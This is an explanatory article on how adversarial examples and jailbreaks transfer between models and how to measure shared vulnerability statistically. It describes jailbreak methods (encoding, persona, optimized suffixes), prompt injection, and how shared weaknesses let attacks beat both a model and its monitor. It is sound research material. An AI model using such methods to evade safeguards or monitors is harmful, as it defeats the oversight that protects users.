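# Transfer of adversarial examples and jailbreaks between AI models as a measure of shared vulnerability

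## Attacks that work on more than one model

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a machine-learning model fail, for example by making an image classifier assign the wrong label or a chatbot give an answer its developer trained it to withhold. An attack made against one model often works on another that the attacker did not use to develop it, which researchers call transfer. Transfer worries security engineers because it lets outsiders attack systems whose workings they cannot see. It is also some evidence that the models share a weakness.

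### Adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a loss, which is a score that rises as the model puts less probability on the correct label. To do this, the training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Doing the same calculation for each pixel, with the parameters held fixed, gives the input gradient. It contains one slope per pixel, and together the slopes give the direction in which small changes to the image raise the loss fastest.

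An attacker can simply take a step in that direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the parameters, J the loss and η the change that the attacker adds. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel with a nonzero slope moves up or down by exactly ε. This ε is the perturbation budget, the furthest any pixel may move. With a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph, and a person could not see the difference. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, they used a budget of 0.25. People can still read the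 digits at that budget, but a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of them wrong.

Small changes to each pixel can fool a classifier because their effects add up over many pixels. A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the products. If an attacker raises pixels with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by ε, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if m is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, each pixel adds an average of 0.005 to the score and together they add 3.9. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its effects mostly cancel.

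The perturbation budget limits how much an attack may change an image, so that the correct label stays the same and researchers don't have to pay people to label the altered images. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) called this setting a toy game that is useful for basic research but a poor model of real attackers, who need not keep their changes small.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request that its safety training should make it refuse. It can be as long and odd as the attacker likes, whereas an adversarial example must stay within a limit on how much it changes the original input. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, a stage called pretraining, after which it will continue almost any text. Developers then add safety training, in which they show the model harmful requests paired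 with refusals and often train it further on pairs of answers with the better one marked.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many jailbreaks to a gap in safety training, which covers a narrower range of inputs than the training that gave the model its abilities. The model may therefore understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Encoding attacks use this gap by putting the request in a cipher, for example, or a less common language. Persona attacks instead give the model a role to play, so that its training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. Optimized suffixes most resemble the image attacks, because a program searches, often using gradients, for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added to the end of the request.

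In prompt injection, someone other than the user can plant instructions in an email or web page. A model that reads the text on the user's behalf may follow those instructions, often harming the user.

Counting successes is harder with language models than with image models. Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same jailbreak can work on only seven of 20 tries. Each answer also has to be judged. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, drew 20 responses to each prompt and had another model label the refusals. The attack success rate, the share of successful attempts on a model, therefore depends on the attack, the judge and the number of tries.

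An attack is called universal if it works on many inputs or requests, even if it works on only one model. The research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology. In July 2026 it ran the same toolkit of attacks against four leading models. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, though the expert time needed was rising for some models. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI priced an automated search by a low-effort attacker, while the institute used experts. Neither result establishes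 how much vulnerability the models share. FAR.AI's price for each model, for example, doesn't show whether the same jailbreaks worked on both Grok and Gemini.

### How to read a transfer matrix

To test for transfer, an experimenter makes attacks against one model, the source, and tries the same attacks on another, the target. (Many papers call the source the surrogate or substitute.) The attacker usually has white-box access to the source, including its parameters and therefore its gradients, but only black-box access to the target. Goodfellow noted that papers use "black box" inconsistently. In some, the attacker may send the target many queries and study its replies, while in others the attacker sees nothing before the final attempt. An attacker who can query the target can train the source to imitate it, and successful transfer is then weak evidence that two independently built models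 fail on the same attacks.

The transfer rate is the share of attacks successful on the source model that also succeed, unchanged, on the target model. Researchers who test several models usually present their results in a matrix. The matrix below uses invented numbers for three models, with 100 attacks made against each. Each cell shows how many of the attacks made against one model succeed on the model being tested.

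| Source of the 100 attacks | Successes on A | Successes on B | Successes on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 50 | 80 | 15 |
| Model C | 45 | 40 | 70 |

The diagonal entries (90, 80 and 70) are ordinary attack success rates, since they count each model's failures under attacks made for it. Each row shows how well attacks made against one model transfer to the others. Attacks made against A break B 60 times and C only 20 times. Each column shows how often one target fails under attacks made against other models. C fails under few of them, while A fails under about half. High numbers throughout a column may mean only that the target is weak, so the raw rates need correcting for that.

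The matrix need not be symmetric. Attacks made against C break A 45 times, but attacks made against A break C only 20 times, so a single score for how similar A and C are can't explain both numbers. Real matrices can be asymmetric too. Goodfellow and colleagues made a network harder to fool by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This hardened network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made against an ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the examples made against the hardened one.

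The transfer rate has a different denominator from the success rate in the matrix. The cell for A's attacks on B shows 60 successes out of 100, but the transfer rate counts only the 90 attacks that broke A. Suppose 57 of the 60 successes are among those 90. The transfer rate is then 57/90, or about 63%, and the other three attacks broke B but not A. The matrix doesn't include the figure of 57, so calculating the transfer rate requires a record of each attack's result on each model.

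### The discovery of transfer

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues date adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013, Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group independently used gradients to build adversarial examples, and Szegedy's group also noticed that they transfer. Images made to fool one neural network often fooled others with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on different data. This was surprising because, if adversarial examples were accidents of one training run, a network trained on other data should have had different ones.

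The following year, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer because neural networks behave in a largely linear way and networks that learn the same task arrive at similar weights. A step that raises one network's loss therefore tends to raise another's. They tested this on digits that a deep network had misclassified. When a plain linear classifier also got the digit wrong, it gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear and gives confident predictions only near particular points, agreed 54.3% of the time. Random guessing among the nine wrong labels would agree about 11% of the time. The linear classifier agreed more often, but even the less linear network agreed far more often than chance, and Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity does not account for every shared mistake.

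Later measurements contradicted the simple form of the argument. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation of the argument, but it refutes only the assumption that the network is linear all along the path. Because a path can cross many regions whose slopes hardly differ, the result doesn't rule out the weaker idea that two networks share a rough overall slope.

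Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether adversarial examples transfer between five kinds of learning algorithm on MNIST: deep networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers. They first trained five models of each kind on separate portions of the data. More than 94% of the examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% between deep networks. In tests across different kinds of model, a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The deep network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying at most 38.27% of the examples from any source. These percentages count every example made for the source model, including those that did not fool it. The attack on decision trees made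 much smaller changes than the other attacks, so the results for its examples are not comparable with the rest.

In the decade since, researchers have found transfer in other kinds of data and between many architectures, as *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. The turning point for language models was a 2023 attack that used optimized suffixes. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, the attack that transferred best succeeded on other models about 43% of the time on average. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), transfer matters in practice because no black-box method at the time could produce universal jailbreaks for large frontier models, so attackers had to build them on open models and transfer them. FAR.AI's 2026 results suggest that black-box methods can now produce them for the weaker frontier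 models.

Chang and colleagues have now put the question from 2013 to language models: does a second training run fail where the first one did? They took small models, of one billion parameters, from 25 pretraining datasets with three runs on each, gave all of them the same safety training, and compared how often each of some 3,200 jailbreak prompts worked. Two copies of one pretraining run, safety-trained with the examples in a different order, correlated at 0.984. Separate runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, and runs on different data at 0.779. Which prompts break a model thus depends a good deal on the accidents of its pretraining run and rather little on its data. But 0.779 is still a high correlation. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run on the same data. The strongest jailbreaks, at this scale at least,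 are mostly common property. (These prompts came from public collections and had no source model, so the study measures overlap in failures without measuring transfer as such.)

### Models that guard other models

Shared vulnerability matters most where one model is supposed to catch another's failures. Developers commonly use a second model to screen users' inputs and the main model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors are also open to attack and "may have correlated failures to the main models". Suppose 10% of attacks succeed against the main model and the monitor misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, but if the same attacks defeat both, 10% do, as many as would succeed without the monitor.

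Early experiments with voting give some idea of where real systems might fall between these extremes. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds. The group made errors on 87.9% of attacks designed against one member, compared with 91.1% of attacks designed against all twelve. Papernot and colleagues had their five different kinds of classifier vote. The most effective attacks, made against the logistic regression member with the same perturbation limit of 0.25, fooled the vote 44.14% of the time. Mixing kinds of classifier seems to have helped, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments attacked different kinds of member.

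People often infer from results like these that if one attack breaks several models, the models share a weakness, and a system that relies on them to catch each other's failures may fail all at once. This is plausible for deliberate attacks. The inference is weaker for failures without an attacker, because two models that are vulnerable to the same jailbreak could still make quite different mistakes on ordinary inputs.

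## Turning transfer rates into a measure of shared vulnerability

A transfer rate of 50% may mean that two models share a weakness, or only that the target fails on half of all attacks. The rate rises when the attacks are stronger, when the target is weaker in general, and when the two models' failures overlap more. Only the overlap reflects shared vulnerability, which means that the models fail on the same attacks more often than their separate failure rates would predict by chance. To isolate it, an experimenter also needs to know how often the target fails on attacks that the source model resisted.

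### Comparing joint failures with chance

Suppose an experimenter makes 1,000 attacks against model A, and 400 of them work. The experimenter then tries all 1,000 on models B and C, including the 600 that failed on A. B and C are each vulnerable to 200 of the 400 attacks that worked on A, so the transfer rate is 50% for both.

| | Of the 400 attacks that broke A | Of the 600 that failed on A | Of all 1,000 |
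|---|---|---|---|
| Broke B | 200 | 30 | 230 |
| Broke C | 200 | 270 | 470 |

If A and B failed independently, B would fail against the same share of attacks whether or not they had broken A. Of all the attacks, 23% break B, so independence predicts that 92 of the 400 that broke A would also break B. The observed number was 200, more than twice as many. For C, the overall rate is 47%, so independence predicts 188 attacks that break both A and C, only slightly fewer than the 200 observed. B clearly shares A's weakness, while C's overlap with A mostly reflects how often C fails against attacks in general.

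The odds ratio puts the comparison into one number. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Among attacks that broke A, the odds of breaking B are 200 to 200, or 1. Among attacks that failed on A they are 30 to 570, or 1/19. The odds ratio is therefore 19: breaking A multiplies the odds of breaking B by 19. For C the odds are 1 and 270/330, which gives a ratio of about 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. With these counts, the 95% confidence interval for C runs from about 0.95 to 1.6, so C may share nothing with A at all. (The interval treats the attacks as independent. If many of them were variants of one template, it should be wider.)

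The transfer rate alone isn't enough for this calculation, because the 30 and the 270 come from attacks that failed on A. Experimenters often discard these attacks, since an attacker has no use for them. Testing a sample of them is enough. If the experimenter had tried only 100 of the 600 on B and five had worked, the odds would still be 5 to 95, or 1/19, and the odds ratio would still be 19. If an attack almost never fails on its source, there are almost no failures to test, and the experimenter would have to weaken the attack to learn anything about overlap.

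Researchers who compare models' ordinary mistakes often use Cohen's kappa instead, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used it to compare the errors of image classifiers with those of people, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extended it to language models. In the example, 770 attacks had the same outcome on A and B (200 broke both and 570 broke neither). By chance, 554 would be expected to, so kappa is 0.48. For A and C, it is 0.05.

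Kappa ranks the pairs the same way here, but its ceiling depends on how often each model fails. Since 400 attacks broke A and only 230 broke B, the two models must differ on at least 170 attacks, so kappa can be at most 0.62. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that differences in accuracy strongly affect kappa, and attributed some of the low agreement between people and models reported in earlier work to this effect. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, so it is better for comparing strong and weak models, but it becomes unstable when any of the four counts is small.

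### Requests of unequal difficulty

Two unrelated models can still produce a high odds ratio if some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. In the invented results below, 80% of attacks with an easy request and 20% of attacks with a hard request succeed against each model.

| | Broke both | Broke only the first | Broke only the second | Broke neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 attacks, easy requests | 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
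| 500 attacks, hard requests | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| All 1,000 | 340 | 160 | 160 | 340 |

Within each kind of request, the models fail independently, so the odds ratio is 1. In the bottom row, the odds ratio is 4.5 and the transfer rate is 68%.

Software engineers met this problem forty years ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote, in the hope that the programs will fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let θ(x) stand for the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers are a random draw, both their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

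P(both fail) − P(first fails) · P(second fails) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = Var(θ)

The rate of joint failures exceeds chance by the variance of the difficulty, so separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. In the table above, the difficulty is either 0.8 or 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.09. Out of 1,000 attacks, 340 are joint breaks, 90 more than the 250 expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

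The remedy is to compare the models within each request. The experimenter tries many attacks on every request, calculates how many joint breaks chance would produce for that request, and adds up the results. In the table this gives 320 + 20 = 340, the number observed. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, a standard statistic for grouped data, combines the comparisons from all the requests into a single figure, which here is 1.

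Grouping by request still leaves differences between attacks, because a strong jailbreak template breaks most models regardless of what they have in common. Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 templates. For every model, they estimated the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request, then subtracted both effects. Before the subtraction, the correlation between safety-trained copies of one pretraining run was 0.210 higher than the correlation between separate runs on the same data. Afterwards, the gap was 0.525. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the correlation between separate runs was then at most about 0.48. Much of the apparent similarity between separately trained models therefore came from templates and requests that work on all of them.

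This adjustment may overcorrect. If two models are both unusually weak against role-play, that weakness may be shared, but the subtraction removes it because it estimates each template's strength separately for each model.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show how much the measured correlation between models can depend on the choice of baseline. They studied correct and incorrect answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions in two datasets, one with 72 language models and the other with 451. Many pairs of models looked strongly correlated when the baseline accounted only for differences in the models' ability. When it also accounted for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess correlations shrank and some turned slightly negative.

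But Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the same models' answers, which can hide real similarities between the models. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, a question that all of them got wrong just looked hard, and almost no correlation between the models remained. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

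For jailbreaks, this is a reason to measure the difficulty of requests on a broad panel of models, preferably one that excludes the pair being compared. Whether to correct for difficulty depends on the purpose. If one model screens another's outputs, an attack that beats both gets through however easy the request was, so the uncorrected count of attacks that beat both is the right figure. The correction matters when the question is whether two models share a weakness that other models lack.

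### What counts as a success

If the target misclassifies an image before anyone alters it, its error on the altered image is not evidence of transfer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured a transfer rate of 13% for one attack between two networks. The target misclassified 32% of all images made with that attack, but networks of this kind misclassified about 22% of unaltered images. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) avoided the problem by using 5,000 images that every target classified correctly.

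The same precaution applies to jailbreaks, since some models answer harmful requests without any attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 unaltered requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, and counted 12 of its answers as harmful. Some test requests aren't harmful at all. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that one published set of 160 includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which two models could both answer without sharing a weakness.

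An untargeted image attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. Untargeted success is poor evidence of a shared weakness when the image is heavily altered, because two classifiers can then fail for unrelated reasons. They are much less likely to both give the attacker's chosen label by accident, particularly when there are 1,000 possible labels, as in the standard ImageNet collection. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) therefore recommends untargeted tests with a small budget of 4/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. It also recommends targeted tests at 16/255, because most targeted attacks at 4/255 succeeded almost 0% of the time, which left nothing to compare.

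Researchers once tested mostly with a perturbation budget of 16/255, but *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a shift to 8/255 and even 4/255 because strong attacks had made the larger budget too easy. An old transfer rate and a new one may therefore differ only because their budgets differ.

**Repeated attempts.** For a jailbreak, much of the budget consists of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison on the open model Llama 2, in which a method that varied the randomness of the model's answers had a success rate of 89% and the suffix attack of 2023 had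 31%. The first method could pick the best of 392 answers to each request, while the second got one. When Chouldechova and colleagues put plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, it gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of them.

In a transfer test, allowing more attempts makes every attack more likely to succeed on every model, and allowing more attempts on one model than on another makes it look weaker than it is. It is better to make the same number of attempts on the source and the target and record the share that succeed. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), for instance, scores an attack's strength by its average result over ten answers and its success by the best of the ten. Attacks should also be retested on their source model, because a single success there may have been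 luck.

Randomness also lowers the maximum transfer rate. Chang and colleagues took prompts that worked on one model at least nine times in ten and tested how many met that standard on another. Between safety-trained copies of the same pretraining run, only 75.0% did, even though the copies' results were almost perfectly correlated overall. The figure was 60.9% for separate runs on the same data and 58.7% for runs on different data. The 60.9% looks much higher against a maximum of 75% than against 100%. To correct the correlations for this noise, they estimated each model's reliability, ρ, by comparing its odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones, then divided the correlation between models a and b by √(ρₐρ_b).

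**Judges.** Whoever decides that an answer is harmful, usually another model, makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. Yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each.

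Mistakes that a judge repeats on both models are worse for measuring overlap than mistakes that differ between them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks break each of two unrelated models, and 10 break both, as chance predicts. Another 100 attacks break neither model, but the judge counts both models' odd replies to them as harmful. The number of recorded joint breaks then rises from 10 to 110, and the odds ratio rises from 1 to 9.6. Random mistakes that differ between the models make a real overlap look smaller.

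Nguyen and colleagues showed how large such errors can be by translating requests into less common languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that checked only for refusal phrases gave these attacks a success rate of 96.0% across three models. A judge that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing gave them 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of 50 selected answers merely translated the request back into English. Counting these as successes would make the three models appear to share a weakness, when in many of the answers they had misunderstood the task.

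To check for shared errors, Chang and colleagues themselves labeled 1,200 answers from four models. Copies of one pretraining run still correlated more closely than separate runs, by 0.156 on the human labels and 0.203 on the judge's. The judge may therefore have inflated the gap, but it didn't create it. The human figure is rough because it is based on so few answers, and its 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.29.

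**Weak targets.** Under a stricter judge, a jailbreak can also fail because the target lacks the knowledge to give a harmful answer. The stricter judge in Nguyen and colleagues' study followed a published scheme that scores a refusal as zero. The scheme rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, then scores it (s + c − 2)/8, with anything above 0.5 counted as a success. A small model that tries to comply but earns only 2 on each scale scores 0.25, so the jailbreak is recorded as a failure, just as if the model had refused. Low transfer to such a model is therefore not evidence that its safety training holds. Recording refusal and quality separately would help, as would checking that the target can handle harmless requests of similar difficulty.

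### The same models under different attacks

The transfer rate also depends on how the attacker makes the adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues tested three methods on four image classifiers: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starts, a variant of it, and the newer Inception v4. They made the examples from 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The fast gradient sign method changes the image in one step. The basic iterative attack repeats this method in small steps, recalculating the gradient each time. The least-likely attack also takes many small steps, but towards the label to which the source model assigns the lowest probability.

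| Attack | Images that the source misclassified | Transfer rate to the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 62–70% | 47–59% |
| Basic iterative | 73–79% | 30–46% |
| Iterative least-likely | 99–100% | 9–15% |

Attacks that worked better on their source transferred worse. Kurakin and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that iterative attacks overfit because many steps can let an attack exploit quirks of one network's parameters that the others lack. The least-likely attack also has a different aim, so its low transfer may not be due to the extra steps alone. Transfer also rose with the perturbation budget. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the number of images that fooled the source by less than 1%, but raised the number that also fooled the target by more than 20%.

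This did not hold for later iterative attacks. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes some of them. One, published in 2018, added momentum, so that each step kept part of the direction of earlier steps, and won both the targeted and untargeted attack contests at NeurIPS 2017. Another, published in 2019, randomly transformed the image at every step to keep the alteration from depending too closely on one network's response. Both take many steps and were built to transfer. A low transfer rate from an early iterative attack may therefore reflect the attack's limits more than the models' independence.

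Wang and colleagues themselves worked in the opposite direction. They made adversarial examples that break chosen models and spare others, which could let a carmaker, say, cause a rival's vehicles to misread a sign while its own read it correctly. With access to all the models' parameters, the attacker looks for an alteration that maximizes

L* = Σ λᵢ L(fᵢ) − Σ λⱼ L(fⱼ)

The first sum runs over the models to attack and the second over the models to protect. L measures how strongly a model favors a wrong label, and the weights λ set how much each model counts. On ImageNet, ordinary attacks made against the network ResNet-50 succeeded 99.87% of the time on ResNet-50 and 50.28% of the time on VGG16, which has a different design. With VGG16 protected, the attacks succeeded 99.63% of the time on ResNet-50 and 0.58% on VGG16. For every combination of the three networks tested on ImageNet, success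 stayed above 98% on the attacked models and below 1% on the protected ones.

The fall from 50.28% to 0.58% can't reflect a change in the weaknesses the models share, because the models themselves didn't change. ResNet-50 evidently has many weaknesses that VGG16 lacks, and an ordinary attack exploits a shared weakness about half the time. Two models can therefore have weaknesses in common despite a near-zero transfer rate, or many separate ones despite a high rate.

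The alterations themselves contain some information about which models they will break. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from an alteration whether it would break both of two models, only the first, only the second, or neither. Their best classifiers were right more than 90% of the time on new examples, compared with 25% for guessing. An attacker who could only query the models could use such a classifier to steer attacks away from a protected model, but much less precisely. At best, 12% of the attacks still broke the protected model.

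Any measure of overlap therefore applies to a pair of models and a particular way of making attacks. Comparisons between pairs may vary less with the attack than the rates themselves do. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) tested three attacks on every pairing of 48 source models with 48 targets, and scored transfer using alterations of equal size. Two of the attacks transferred better than the third, but pairs with high scores under one attack tended to have high scores under the others.

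## Theory: gradient alignment between models

If different attacks consistently transfer well between the same pairs of models, something about those pairs must help attacks transfer. One candidate is gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two models' input gradients. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the angle is small, an attacker who follows the source model's gradient also raises the target model's loss. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) works out how much that loss rises.

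### How much the target's loss rises

Let g be the target model's input gradient at an image x, and ĝ the source model's. The attacker adds a change δ to x whose length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, is at most ε. So ε limits the change to the whole image, not to each pixel separately.

The derivation starts by treating the target's loss near x as a straight slope:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · g

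The product δ · g multiplies each pixel's change by the target's slope for that pixel and adds up the results. The attacker doesn't know g, so picks the δ that raises the source's loss most. On the same straight-line assumption, this means spending the whole budget along the source's gradient:

δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

where ‖ĝ‖ is the gradient's length. Inserting this δ into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

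Δℓ = ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g)

A white-box attack on the target would follow g, with a cosine of 1, and raise the loss by ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box loss increase that the transferred attack achieves.

Suppose the budget is 0.5. For a target with a gradient of size 10 and a cosine of 0.2, the loss rises by 0.5 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.0. For a target with a gradient of size 40 and a cosine of only 0.1, it rises by 2.0. The less aligned target's loss rises twice as much, so a high transfer rate doesn't establish that two models' gradients are well aligned.

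Gradient size also helps explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other, since the cosine between two models' gradients is the same in both directions. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compared two ResNet-50 classifiers, one ordinary and one hardened by training on adversarial examples, which shrinks most gradient components towards zero. With changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, attacks made against the hardened network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time, while attacks made against the ordinary network fooled the hardened one 0.4% of the time.

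The same paper corrects for weak targets by dividing each transfer figure by the target's white-box success rate, which was 100% for the ordinary network and 32.2% for the hardened one. That leaves 5.6% against 1.2%, still a more than fourfold difference. The correction is rough because success rates don't rise in proportion to loss. A per-pixel budget also changes the formula. The best attack is then the fast gradient sign method, and the fraction of damage that survives is

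Σ sign(ĝᵢ) · gᵢ / Σ |gᵢ|

If the two models' signs agree on pixels that carry 55% of the target's total slope and disagree on the remaining 45%, the transferred attack does 10% of the damage that an attack computed on the target itself would do. Because only the target's slopes weight the pixels, this fraction, unlike the cosine, can change when the source and target swap roles.

### What counts as a high cosine

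A cosine of 0.05 between two models' gradients, which corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees, can be well above chance when the input has many dimensions. In such a space, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colors, or 150,528 values, so chance gives about 0.0026, and 0.05 is 19 times that. An MNIST digit has only 784 pixels, so chance gives 0.036, and a cosine of 0.05 on a single image would mean little.

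Real gradients, however, are not random directions, because neighboring pixels tend to have related slopes and two models may both be sensitive mainly to the object in the middle of the picture. If this left only 1,000 effectively independent directions, the typical size of a chance cosine would be about 0.03. A safer baseline is the cosine between one model's gradient on an image and the other model's gradient on a different image. Averaging over many images also helps, because chance cosines are negative as often as positive and mostly cancel.

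*RobustBlack* (2024) averaged the cosine over 1,000 ImageNet images for each pair of source and target. Hardened targets aligned better with hardened sources than with ordinary ones, even when the hardened source differed greatly from the target in architecture and size.

### Experiments on digits, malware and faces

Demontis and colleagues tested three quantities. The first two, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the source's gradient, come from the formula. The third, which is not in the formula, is the variance of the source's loss at a given input when the source is retrained on fresh samples of similar data. They included it because an attacker looks for inputs where one particular source's loss is high, and if training on a different sample would have changed which inputs those are, they probably differ for the target too.

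The cosine can be compared across learning algorithms, but gradient size and loss variance can be compared only between models that use the same one. In the digit experiment, for example, a logistic regression model had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool.

Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The source and target models were each trained on their own 5,900 images, and the attacks altered 1,000 others. Each kind of classifier had a simple and a complex version, made mostly by varying the penalty on large parameters, and the whole experiment was repeated ten times. For all five kinds with usable gradients, the complex version had larger gradients and made more errors under white-box attack. Attacks made on the simple version generally transferred better, and its loss varied less. Attacks made on source models trained on a fifth of the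 images transferred about as well as those made on models trained on the full set.

To test whether gradient alignment predicts transfer, they divided the target's error rate under the transferred attack by its error rate under a white-box attack. This measure is sensible because the formula predicts that the cosine determines the ratio, not the raw error rate. The ratio was significantly correlated with alignment. Attacks on models with well-aligned gradients also altered the inputs in similar ways.

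Random forests, which are collections of decision trees, have no gradients, so the formula doesn't explain why attacks made against other models fooled them easily. One tree checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

In the Android malware experiments, each app was a list of 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features but not remove any, so that the malware would still work. The main findings held, and the differences between simple and complex models were again significant. Random forests resisted the attacks much better this time, probably because an attack that changes so few features rarely affects enough of the trees.

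The experiments on faces used poisoning, in which the attacker adds altered examples to the training data to make the finished model err on ordinary images. The derivation still holds if the loss on clean validation images replaces the loss on the altered image. Demontis and colleagues used only 300 training images and found no significant difference between simple and complex sources. In a similar poisoning experiment on digits, the best sources were usually about as complex as the target, and for support vector machines a more variable loss even helped.

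Gradient alignment was associated with transfer throughout, so it has better support than loss variance, whose effect depended on the type of attack. But the models were small binary classifiers, and many were linear or nearly so, which is where a linear approximation ought to work.

### Curvature

The straight-line formula leaves out how the slope changes along the way. The next term in the approximation is ½ε²c, where c is the curvature of the target's loss in the direction of the attack. If the two gradients are at right angles, the formula predicts no increase in loss, but with a budget of 0.5 and a curvature of 20, the loss still rises by ½ × 0.25 × 20 = 2.5. Doubling the budget doubles the straight-line term but quadruples the curvature term, so alignment at the original image matters less as attacks get larger.

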